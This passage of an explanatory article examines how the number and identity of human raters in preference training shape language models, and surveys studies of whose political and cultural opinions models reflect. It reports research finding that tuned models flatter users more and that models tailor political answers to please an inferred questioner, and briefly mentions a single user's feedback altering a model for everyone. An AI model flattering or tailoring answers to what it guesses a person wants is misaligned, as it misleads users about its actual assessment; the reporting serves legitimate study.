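| WebGPT | 5 of 56 people supplied 50% | At most about 18 |
| Community Alignment | Busiest of 3,603 people supplied at most 0.5% | At least about 188 |

Training can turn one busy rater's preference into a visible change in the model. Suppose a rater with a 4% share always prefers answer A on some issue and everyone else's choices split evenly. The pooled preference for A is then 52%. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that favours neither answer, the trained model would give A about 69% of the time, up from 50% without that rater. If the rater supplied 10% of the data, the average among WebGPT's top five, the figure would be 88%. In a pool of 200 people who each did the same amount, one such rater would raise it only to about 52%.

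As in the earlier examples, these figures assume perfect training and an issue on which the other raters are evenly divided.

### Why more work from the same people doesn't help

The obvious remedy for a small pool is to collect more comparisons, but if they come from the same people, they reduce only part of the error. Suppose n raters each make m comparisons that raise the same issue. The variance of the pool's average preference, a measure of its chance error, is:

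variance = B/n + W/(n × m)

B measures how much raters' underlying preferences differ, and W measures how much one rater's choices vary between comparisons. Increasing m shrinks only the second part, so the developer has to add people to shrink the first.

For example, suppose the population is evenly divided overall, and individual raters' chances of preferring A typically lie about 20 percentage points above or below 50%. B is then 0.04 and W is 0.21. The typical error, meaning the square root of the variance, is:

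- 3.9 points with 40 raters making 10 comparisons each
- 3.2 points with the same 40 raters making 100 comparisons each
- 1.2 points with 400 raters making 10 comparisons each

The second and third options both produce 4,000 comparisons, but even an unlimited number from the original 40 people would leave an error of about 3.2 points. More comparisons from them are still useful if they cover new subjects, because the reward model then learns more about what those 40 people like, though no more about whether anyone else agrees.

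Researchers can overlook the influence of a few raters if they treat each rating as coming from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many raters a reliable comparison between models needs. For DICES, a chatbot safety dataset, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on one measure when the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across conversations.

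### Do models learn individual people's habits?

The classic evidence comes from *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019). Geva, Goldberg and Berant trained BERT, an early Google language model, on three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers, and ran three main tests.

First, the researchers gave the model the identity of each example's writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, but that gain was not statistically significant.

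Second, they tested whether the model could identify, from the text alone, which of the five most prolific writers had written an example. On CommonsenseQA, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for these writers, where 1 is perfect.

Third, they tested the model on writers who were absent from its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for groups of five occasional writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random examples. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. Some writers produce harder questions, which could also lower accuracy, so the researchers moved a small part of each busy writer's work into the training data. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that unfamiliar writing habits had caused some of the errors. The effect on MNLI was marginal, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and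 less concentrated.

These workers wrote text, whereas raters mostly choose between answers that models wrote, which leaves fewer personal traces. Raters in some projects, including Anthropic's, also wrote the prompts, so a reward model could in principle recognise the prompts of a rater who wrote many and learn which answers that rater prefers. Geva and colleagues' experiments do not test this.

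Raters differ in what they prefer as well as in how harshly they score. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a program to find consistent differences between paired answers, such as whether one uses more emojis or gives more practical advice, and then estimated how much each difference affected raters' choices. On Community Alignment, a few examples from a rater were enough to learn personal weights that improved predictions of that rater's other choices.

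*RE-PO* (2025) describes a training method that estimates how reliable each rater is and gives less weight to unreliable ones. On MultiPref, a preference dataset with 227 identified raters, it rated most people as highly reliable but a sizeable minority as less so. Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1% with this method. Changing how much weight each rater gets can noticeably change the finished model. But a method like this may mistake unusual taste for carelessness, and a higher score from an AI judge doesn't rule that out.

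### Tracing a model's errors to single comparisons

Researchers can also work backwards from a reward model's mistakes to the comparisons that caused them. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how the model's error on a set of trusted test comparisons would change if one training comparison counted slightly more:

influence of comparison i = −g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(i)

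g(i) is the gradient for comparison i, a list of numbers showing how small changes to the model's settings would affect its error on that comparison. g(test) is the same for the test set, and H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the training error curves as the settings change. A positive result means that the comparison makes the model worse on the test set. The exact calculation is too expensive for a large model, so Min and colleagues used an approximation.

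To check the method, they took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and reversed 6.56% of them to favour longer answers. Given one reversed comparison and one untouched one, the method would rate the reversed one as more harmful about 80% of the time. When they instead reversed 4.17% to favour flattery, the figure was 71%.

They also applied the method to Anthropic's original data. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores to be mislabelled, meaning that they disagreed with the original rater, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. The paper credits only two people with providing these labels. The result also depends on the trusted test set, which here favoured concise answers. Whoever chooses that set has a lot of influence, especially as the method still worked with only 50 test comparisons.

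Min and colleagues traced errors to individual comparisons rather than to raters. They did not try adding up the scores of each rater's comparisons, which would give a rough estimate of that rater's effect on the reward model.

A few votes can also decide a public ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing two votes from Chatbot Arena, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first. In both votes, a visitor had preferred a much weaker model to GPT-4-0125-preview, which took first place once those votes were gone. The Bradley–Terry formula gives such upsets a lot of weight, and the top two models must have been almost tied. A tiny difference in scores can flip a ranking, so this result doesn't mean that two comparisons could transform a trained model. However, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a single user's feedback can alter a model for everyone.

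### When is a small pool better?

Developers have good reasons to rely on a few people. Comparing two WebGPT answers took about ten minutes, because raters had to check whether a cited source supported each claim. OpenAI gave its contractors a video, detailed written instructions and a paid trial of a few hours. A three-hour trial takes as long as 18 comparisons, so it makes more sense to train a few people who will each make hundreds of comparisons than many who will each make ten.

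WebGPT's raters agreed with OpenAI's researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. Anthropic's workers, who mostly relied on their own sense of what was helpful or harmful, agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. The tasks differed, and OpenAI counted some near-misses as half an agreement, so rater training may explain only part of this gap.

Guidelines may also make raters' work more useful. In an experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model improved by 0.4 points with comparisons from raters who saw only the conversation and two answers, and by 1.1 points when the raters also received guidelines and a description of what a good answer needed. The benefit of guidelines is uncertain, though, because the raters worked on a different set of comparisons each time, and the sets differed by up to 0.6 points in earlier tests.

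A small team can also discuss hard cases. *OSReward* (2026) used six computer science graduate students to judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. The students first tried the software, then three of them judged each attempt independently and wrote down their reasons. Three experienced researchers settled disagreements. The process took about 800 hours of work. Recruiting hundreds of members of the public would have added little, because whether an agent completed its task doesn't depend on the judge's values.

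A developer who wants to estimate each rater's reliability has another reason to keep the pool small when the budget is limited. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) finds that adding judges improves a ranking of models when there are plenty of comparisons, but can make it less accurate when there are few, because each judge then supplies too little data. The study concerns evaluation rather than training, but the same trade-off probably applies to any method that has to learn about individual raters.

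Small pools are therefore best for tasks whose answers qualified people can check, such as judging whether code works, whether a source supports a claim or whether a response breaks a precise rule. Coyne argues that if raters' judgments serve as evidence about what is correct, developers should favour people with relevant expertise and may exclude those without it. High agreement among raters is also a sign of quality on these tasks, but on a question of values it may mean only that the developer chose similar people or trained them to give the same answer.

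When a few raters supply most of the data, one person's bad habits can affect the model, even on checkable tasks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort their choices and, in turn, the trained model. If that happens, a tired rater who supplies 10% of the data will do more damage than one who supplies 0.1%. Having several people judge each item, as in *OSReward*, reduces this risk.

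Consistency is a poor reason to rely on a few raters for questions about tone, offensiveness or how to discuss a moral dispute. Community Alignment spread the work across thousands of raters and told them to use only their own opinions. Anthropic also left "harmful" undefined, partly because it hoped the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking. But about 20 people supplied 80% of its early data, so it lacked the breadth of a large crowd as well as the consistency of a trained team.

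## What happens when a model is trained on one group's ratings?

The worked examples above predict that a modest difference between two groups' ratings can become a large difference between the models trained on them. Researchers can test this by training the same model twice and changing only whose ratings it learns from. Few have done so, and the size of the effect they found varies greatly with the subject and how they measured it.

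### Models tuned on opposed groups

The most direct test is in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated every answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 different answers. The answers came from a small model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to reply as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy, so raters saw a wide range of views.

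The researchers then used DPO to tune seven open models on one group's ratings at a time. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

| Groups | Quality | How the raters differed | How the tuned models differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower | Women's version scored 0.035 lower |
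| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27% higher | Liberals' version scored 0.049 higher |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | Black raters' odds of giving a higher rating were 44% higher | White raters' version scored 0.046 higher |

The differences between raters are differences in odds, and the differences in probability are smaller. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, an otherwise similar man would have about a 45% chance. Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

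All three differences between the tuned models were statistically significant. The liberal and conservative versions differed by about five in every hundred answers in how many counted as emotionally aware, which is large compared with the total gain of 0.083 from tuning on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings. The difference in toxicity was more modest. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.24, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's versions.

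On emotional awareness, conservative and Black raters gave the answers higher marks, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower. These raters may have approved of answers that stricter raters rejected, which would teach a model a lower standard. But GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, and its standard may be closer to that of liberal and White raters. *Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models with no tuning for the task agreed more with liberal raters about comments on LGBTQ+ news. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but they did not have each group rate the finished models. The results show that the models differed, but they don't establish that the one tuned on conservatives' ratings served conservatives worse.

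Models tuned on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from models tuned on men's, and models tuned on different groups' emotional-awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity. But training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on the emotional-awareness ratings did. The models apparently learned something general about answering politely from all the groups' ratings, and something narrower from each group's.

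These results are limited in several ways. The largest model had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, and two of the seven models did no better than guessing on a test of general knowledge. All the prompts concerned gender. People within each group also disagreed a lot, so a "conservative" model, for example, was trained on a mixture of quite different opinions. Agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

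Using seven models is also less reassuring than it seems, because all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. The 138 Black participants supplied only 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If those ratings happened to be unusual, all seven models would have been skewed in the same way. Training models on two random groups of raters would show how large a gap chance alone can produce, but the paper does not report such a comparison.

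### Does it matter more how developers combine the ratings?

Ali and colleagues found larger effects when they changed how they handled disagreement among raters. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, about 53% more than the 0.158 reduction from a majority vote. That difference is more than twice the difference between the women's and men's versions. Training only on answers that all raters agreed on reduced toxicity by 0.039.

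Part of the explanation may be the amount of data. Each answer had about three raters, so a majority vote replaces about three labels with one. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement discards most of the dataset. But averaging also leaves one label per answer, and it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating. Averaging preserves some information about how strongly raters felt, which a majority vote can lose. That information seems to help, because converting the five-point scale to a yes-or-no rating weakened the effect from 0.242 to 0.198.

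The training algorithm made an even bigger difference. On combined toxicity and emotional-awareness data, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by only 0.020.

None of these choices replaces a balanced pool. A developer that keeps every rating from a mostly liberal pool still has mostly liberal ratings. Lower toxicity shows only that a model writes fewer answers that GPT-4o-mini classifies as toxic, not that it represents more people's views.

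### Earlier tests with classifiers

Researchers had already run similar experiments on classifiers, which label comments instead of writing answers. *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) compares toxicity classifiers trained on men's labels and on women's. When women had labelled the test comments, the classifiers trained on men's labels caught 42% of the toxic ones and those trained on women's labels caught 43%. When men had labelled the test comments, the figures were 46% and 47%. The share caught therefore depended more on who labelled the test comments (a difference of four percentage points) than on who labelled the training comments (one point).

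The effect may be larger when the comments concern a particular group or a political dispute. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) reports that a model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels distinguished harmless comments containing words such as "queer" from toxic comments better than a model trained on a control group's labels. Pofcher and colleagues asked one Republican, one Democrat and one independent to label each comment in their dataset. Classifiers tuned on the three sets of labels differed considerably in how they labelled new comments. This fits the earlier evidence that group differences in ratings are concentrated in a small share of the material.

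### Training on one country's judgments

Experiments that compare countries often change the language as well as the raters. In *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, Jinnai (2024) tried to separate the two. The experiment used two collections of short sentences, with each sentence labelled for whether it described something morally wrong. Workers in Japan labelled one collection, and workers in the United States, Canada and Britain labelled the other. Jinnai machine-translated each collection into the other language, then used DPO to tune three Japanese models on each of the four datasets. The table shows how often the models matched Japanese workers' judgments of new sentences.

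| Judgments used for tuning | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| Japanese, in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Japanese, translated into English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| US, Canadian and British, translated into Japanese | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| US, Canadian and British, in English | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

For all three models, tuning on Japanese judgments in English worked better than tuning on the other countries' judgments in Japanese, although for Swallow the gap was less than one point. Japanese workers had labelled the test sentence "I'm addicted to gambling" as wrong. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that the sentence contained no moral error, while CALM2, after tuning on the Japanese judgments, replied that gambling was morally wrong.

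These effects look much larger than those in the US–German study, but culture is probably not the only cause. The sentences used to tune models on Japanese judgments came from the same collection as the test, so they were closer to it in style. The two groups of workers also came from different crowdsourcing sites. On the test from the English-speaking countries, Swallow scored 78.8% when trained on Japanese judgments and 66.1% when trained on American, Canadian and British ones, the opposite of what we would expect if culture explained the results.

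In a second experiment, Jinnai tuned CALM2 on ordinary Chatbot Arena questions, using a reward model trained mostly on English and Spanish data. Accuracy on the Japanese morality test rose from 55.6% to 72.1%, a gain almost three-quarters as large as the one from training on Japanese judgments. Much of the improvement therefore did not require Japanese raters.

For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected preferences about free-text answers, which are closer to what chatbot developers use. Native speakers scored answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, with only two main raters for Chinese, two for Arabic and five for Japanese. Tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the Chinese data raised its average score on Chinese questions from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 10. The best of three general preference datasets raised it to only 4.2. Mistral 7B, which started with little knowledge of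 these cultures, barely improved on Chinese or Japanese questions.

However, this comparison changed the questions as well as the raters. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama only on their raters' scores for questions about foreign cultures, its performance on questions about the raters' own culture fell. A mixture of local and foreign questions worked best. At least part of the benefit therefore came from the questions' topics, though native raters may well be necessary to judge these answers.

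*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM to tune reward models on ratings from one country at a time. Across seven countries, a small reward model's accuracy in predicting local raters' choices rose from 58.6% to 62.1% on average, although it fell for South Africa. A larger reward model, from the Tülu 3 project, improved only from 62.6% to 62.9%. Even the small model's gain may come from tuning on PRISM's conversations in general rather than from learning local taste. Checking this would require comparing each model with one tuned on another country's ratings.

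Tuning a model for a country's culture can also fail to bring its answers closer to those of the country's population. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compares the answers of models fine-tuned for German or Mexican culture with survey responses. For each country, the match with demographic groups improved in only 18 of 48 comparisons and became slightly worse on average.

### Tastes that raters share

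Training on one group's ratings may add little because people in different groups like many of the same things. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned two years later to compare versions of Llama 3.1 8B without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they scored a version trained on everyone's PRISM ratings 4.3 points above the original model. A version also trained to adapt to each participant's own past ratings scored only about 1.5 points above that.

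Both tuned versions wrote longer answers, flattered people more and behaved more like a friend. Participants tended to reward all three, and answer length accounted for much of the pooled version's advantage. If every group likes flattery, a more diverse pool will still reward it.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) show in *BA-DPO* how strongly training can amplify a shared bias. They signed answers with first names that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 raters who tended to favour certain names. Given two equally good answers, a typical rater would have chosen the one with the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time. The model used favoured and other names equally often before DPO, but used the favoured ones 96% of the time afterwards.

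As in the earlier worked examples, a change this large depends on the choices being otherwise evenly balanced. The US–German study averaged its results across many answers, so similar changes on the few questions that divided raters most evenly could be hidden.

### Can narrow training data predict a model's politics?

Training on a group's choices can clearly change a model's behaviour without making it resemble the group's. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model. One learned from 99 examples that named a favourite sports team from the American South, and the other from 98 that named a team from a coastal state. Terry predicted that the Southern version would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, then asked both for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political questions.

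Both versions' answers changed substantially, but in much the same way. Their answers favored gun rights more than the original model's did, yet neither version became clearly conservative or liberal overall. When rating support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, the original model answered 5 out of 9, while both new versions often answered 0.

The models may simply have learned to state blunt opinions, because every training example stated one, whereas the original model usually denied having opinions. Training also made them less coherent. When Terry asked the coastal version to explain a score of 9 for supporting abortion, one reply was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Some of the apparent political change may therefore be random.

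Terry trained the models on example answers rather than ratings, and the team names did not come from a pool of Southern or coastal raters. The experiment is still a useful warning, because a researcher who had tuned only the Southern version might have attributed its support for gun rights to Southern values, when the coastal teams had the same effect. If a developer trains a model on one group's ratings and the model's political answers change, the developer should likewise try the same amount of data from another group before concluding that the raters' politics caused the change.

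## Whose opinions do trained models express?

Researchers can ask a trained model questions from opinion surveys and see which groups of people answer most like it. Tuned chatbots have mostly answered like liberal, educated Americans, but researchers disagree about how much this pattern appears outside surveys.

### Comparing a model with a survey

The best-known test of this kind is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). It combines 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships, with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The researchers give the model each question with lettered answers and record the probability it assigns to each letter. They leave out "Refused", rescale the rest to add up to 100%, and compare the resulting percentages with each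 group's.

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps responses must move along the scale to turn one set of percentages into the other. The measure accounts for the order of the answers, so "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Here is an invented question with four answers:

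| Answer | Group X | Group Y | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 5% | 80% |
| A fair amount | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Not too much | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| Not at all | 5% | 50% | 0% |

W is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The model's totals after the first three answers are 80%, 100% and 100%, and Group X's are 50%, 80% and 95%. The gaps are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, so W is 0.55 and the similarity is 1 − 0.55/3, or 0.82. For Group Y, W is 2.05 and the similarity is 0.32.

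A model that gave every answer 25% would score 0.75 with both groups. Its average would be higher than that of the model in the table, although it expresses no opinion. A high average can therefore mean that a model is undecided, so comparing the groups' scores to see which are higher is more informative.

### OpenAI's early models and American opinion

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. The table shows the closest and furthest groups for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback.

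| Trait | davinci: closest | davinci: furthest | text-davinci-003: closest | text-davinci-003: furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Moderate (0.792) | Very liberal (0.768) | Liberal (0.721) | Very conservative (0.661) |
| Party | Other (0.794) | Republican (0.769) | Democrat (0.718) | Republican (0.679) |
| Income | Under $30,000 (0.801) | $100,000 or more (0.777) | $100,000 or more (0.708) | Under $30,000 (0.692) |
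| Education | Less than high school (0.801) | Postgraduate (0.775) | Postgraduate (0.716) | Less than high school (0.684) |
| Age | 18–29 (0.795) | 65 or over (0.770) | 30–49 (0.702) | 50–64 (0.696) |
| Religion | Roman Catholic (0.792) | Orthodox (0.752) | Agnostic (0.716) | Orthodox (0.692) |

The order reversed for income and education, and the tuned model was closest to liberals, Democrats and agnostics. These gaps are small on any one question. The tuned model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.039, which is equivalent to moving about 12 of every 100 responses by one step on a four-answer question.

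Santurkar and colleagues name people aged 65 or over among the groups that all the models represent poorly. That is clear for the base model, but text-davinci-003's scores for the four age groups differ by at most 0.006.

The tuned model scored lower with every group, partly because it typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one answer. On one question, it gave over 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, a higher approval rate than in any large group of people. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which training turns a modest majority into near-uniform behaviour. The smallest model, ada, scored highest with all five ideological groups, perhaps because it spread its probability widely across the answers.

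The comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning, because text-davinci-003 descends from a different base model. AI21's j1-grande and its tuned version are a better pair. Santurkar and colleagues describe the tuned version as similar to the base models, and it stayed closest to people on low incomes. But after tuning, the model went from slightly closer to Republicans (by 0.005) to closer to Democrats (by 0.019), a change nearly as large as the one between OpenAI's two models.

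Even text-davinci-003 did not give liberal answers on every topic. On religion, for example, its answers were closest to those of conservatives. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers modestly closer to that group's, but models still matched some groups better than others.

### From American groups to countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared an early Anthropic model's answers with those of people in many countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They measured similarity with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two sets of percentages and does not depend on the order of the answers.

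The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. But they can still differ widely from the answers given in even the most similar country. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

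The model's answers did not move closer to Russian opinion when the questions were asked in Russian, but they did when it was asked how a Russian would answer. With that prompt, it sometimes exaggerated. For example, it gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, whereas about 31% of Russians gave that answer, the same share as in the United States.

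### What changes during tuning?

Anthropic's test covered one finished model, so it could not show at which stage of training the resemblance arose. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models at successive stages. It tested two base models, four chat models built on them (Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr), and, where developers had released them, the intermediate versions fine-tuned only on example answers.

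The opinion comparison used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. Tuning moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. Llama 2 matched American opinion better than Jordanian opinion by 0.3 percentage points before tuning and 4.5 points afterwards. The gap between its match with American and Chinese opinion grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points, also in favour of the United States. The base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, but the chat model was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The other models showed similar trends. Tuning barely changed how closely the models matched American opinion relative to opinion in Germany, Australia or Brazil, so they became more Western rather than specifically American.

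Ryan and colleagues also tested the models on American, Indian and Nigerian English, using transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. They gave each model a transcript that stopped just before the correct guess, and the model had to name the word. Before tuning, accuracy was about 5% for Llama and 8% for Mistral in all three dialects. Tuning Mistral on the example answers used for Starling raised its accuracy by 36 points on American conversations, 28 on Nigerian ones and 20 on Indian ones. Across all the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point before tuning to as much as 17.1 points after.

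Tuning helped everyone but helped Americans most. Almost all of the gap appeared while the models were learning from example answers, before they were trained on any preference data. Some of the gap may have existed earlier but been hidden, since models that get only 5–8% right have little room to differ.

Although the developers focused on English, reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and did not fall significantly in any. Tülu's example answers were supposed to be in English, but about 13% were in other languages, which probably explains its gains. Zephyr's example answers were 99.9% English, and it got significantly worse in six of the nine languages on a second test, which involved finding answers in a passage.

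### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model used to train Starling. They collected 554 questions about countries from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score the same answer with each of 181 countries filled in. On average, it ranked the United States above 99.4% of the other countries, behind only Morocco. Its ranking was also close to American public opinion, with a correlation of 0.93 with a 2017 Gallup poll of US adults and 0.85 with a 2023 one (1 would mean an identical order).

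Starling, the chat model trained with this reward model, did not share its ranking of countries and stayed close to the ranking of its base model, Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries rarely came up during tuning, so tuning did not pass on the reward model's ranking. However, they measured the chat model's ranking by how predictable each sentence was to the model, and its written answers might have given a different result. Either way, bias in a reward model is not enough to show that the finished model has the same bias.

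*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the answers of seven open reward models, including Starling's, with those of the groups in OpinionQA. The models' answers best matched those of Southerners and people with less formal education. The match was also relatively close for people with incomes under $30,000, and relatively weak for some religious groups and people at either political extreme. The order of the groups was fairly consistent across the seven models (an average correlation of 0.67), especially for income and party. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group barely improved the match and often made it worse.

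This is almost the opposite of text-davinci-003 and much closer to the base models. Reward models may keep some of their base models' leanings. The way opinions were measured may also explain the result. Elle converted the reward scores into percentages, and if these were fairly even, they would best match the groups whose members disagree most with each other. In that case, the reward models would not be rewarding poor Southerners' opinions more than anyone else's.

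### The picture in 2026

Newer models still lean left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) repeated the OpinionQA comparison on six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57–63% of 1,540 questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 that divided the parties most.

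*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found a similar lean outside the United States. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models clustered to the left of the parliament's centre. The leading models from different companies agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party do, and a developer's country did not predict its model's position. National differences may show up on other subjects. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes a Chinese model that leans left like most others but differs from them on geopolitics, a difference that a Swiss election questionnaire would largely miss.

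The main possible exception is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests models through longer role-play conversations, seven of eight models leaned left. Grok leaned slightly right, but its answers varied so much that the result was not statistically significant. Earlier studies of Grok also conflict.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports the most recent test. In September and October 2026, five consumer chatbots, all versions of Claude, Gemini or Mistral's chatbot, scored 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the United States. The average score was +2.65 for Barack Obama's actions, +2.04 for Joe Biden's, −0.67 for Donald Trump's in his first term and −2.95 for Trump's in his second. All five chatbots ranked the administrations in the same order. This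 is strong evidence that the chatbots agree but weaker evidence of political bias, because there is no correct score to compare with and Claude had helped to choose the actions. Vasilyev also cites a 36-week study that found a small drift to the right in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

### Do survey answers reflect ordinary behaviour?

People rarely give a chatbot a multiple-choice survey. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that such tests show little about the answers people get. They used the Political Compass Test, which asks respondents whether they agree or disagree with 62 statements and offers no neutral option.

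They first gave ten models the statements without insisting on a choice. Four never picked an option, and even the model that chose most often failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. Most of these responses stated that an AI has no personal opinions, and many then gave arguments for both sides. Earlier researchers had usually avoided this by ordering the model to choose, which produces a position the model would not otherwise have taken.

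When Röttger and colleagues did force a choice, small changes in wording could change the answer. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten versions of the prompt, it gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements. When they asked instead for a short piece of writing, such as a blog post, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 23. Neither switched the other way on any statement, so the multiple-choice format may have encouraged the models to agree with whatever statement they were given.

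This seriously weakens any claim that a model "has" a certain ideology, but it weakens comparisons less. Both models stayed in the test's left-libertarian quarter however Röttger and colleagues worded the question. Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answers and changed the instructions, and found that the order of models and groups stayed largely the same. Wording may also matter less in newer models. Barmettler cites a 2026 study in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in answers, and phrasing under 2%.

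A model's answers can depend far more on who is asking than on how the question is worded. On 500 partisan questions, the six models Törnberg and Schimmel tested gave answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time. When the researchers added "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to 14–43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%. Before some questions, the researchers also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When told nothing about that person, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the usual leftward lean comes from models tailoring their answers to please an imagined researcher.

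That explanation is plausible, but some models may instead have read the added sentence as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican would, which is role-play rather than flattery. Either way, a Republican who mentions their politics may get very different answers from those in a standard test. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) finds that newer leading models adapt to political context more reliably than small or older ones, so this problem may grow. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns that a user's wording and assumptions can also shift a model's stance, even if the user never mentions a party.

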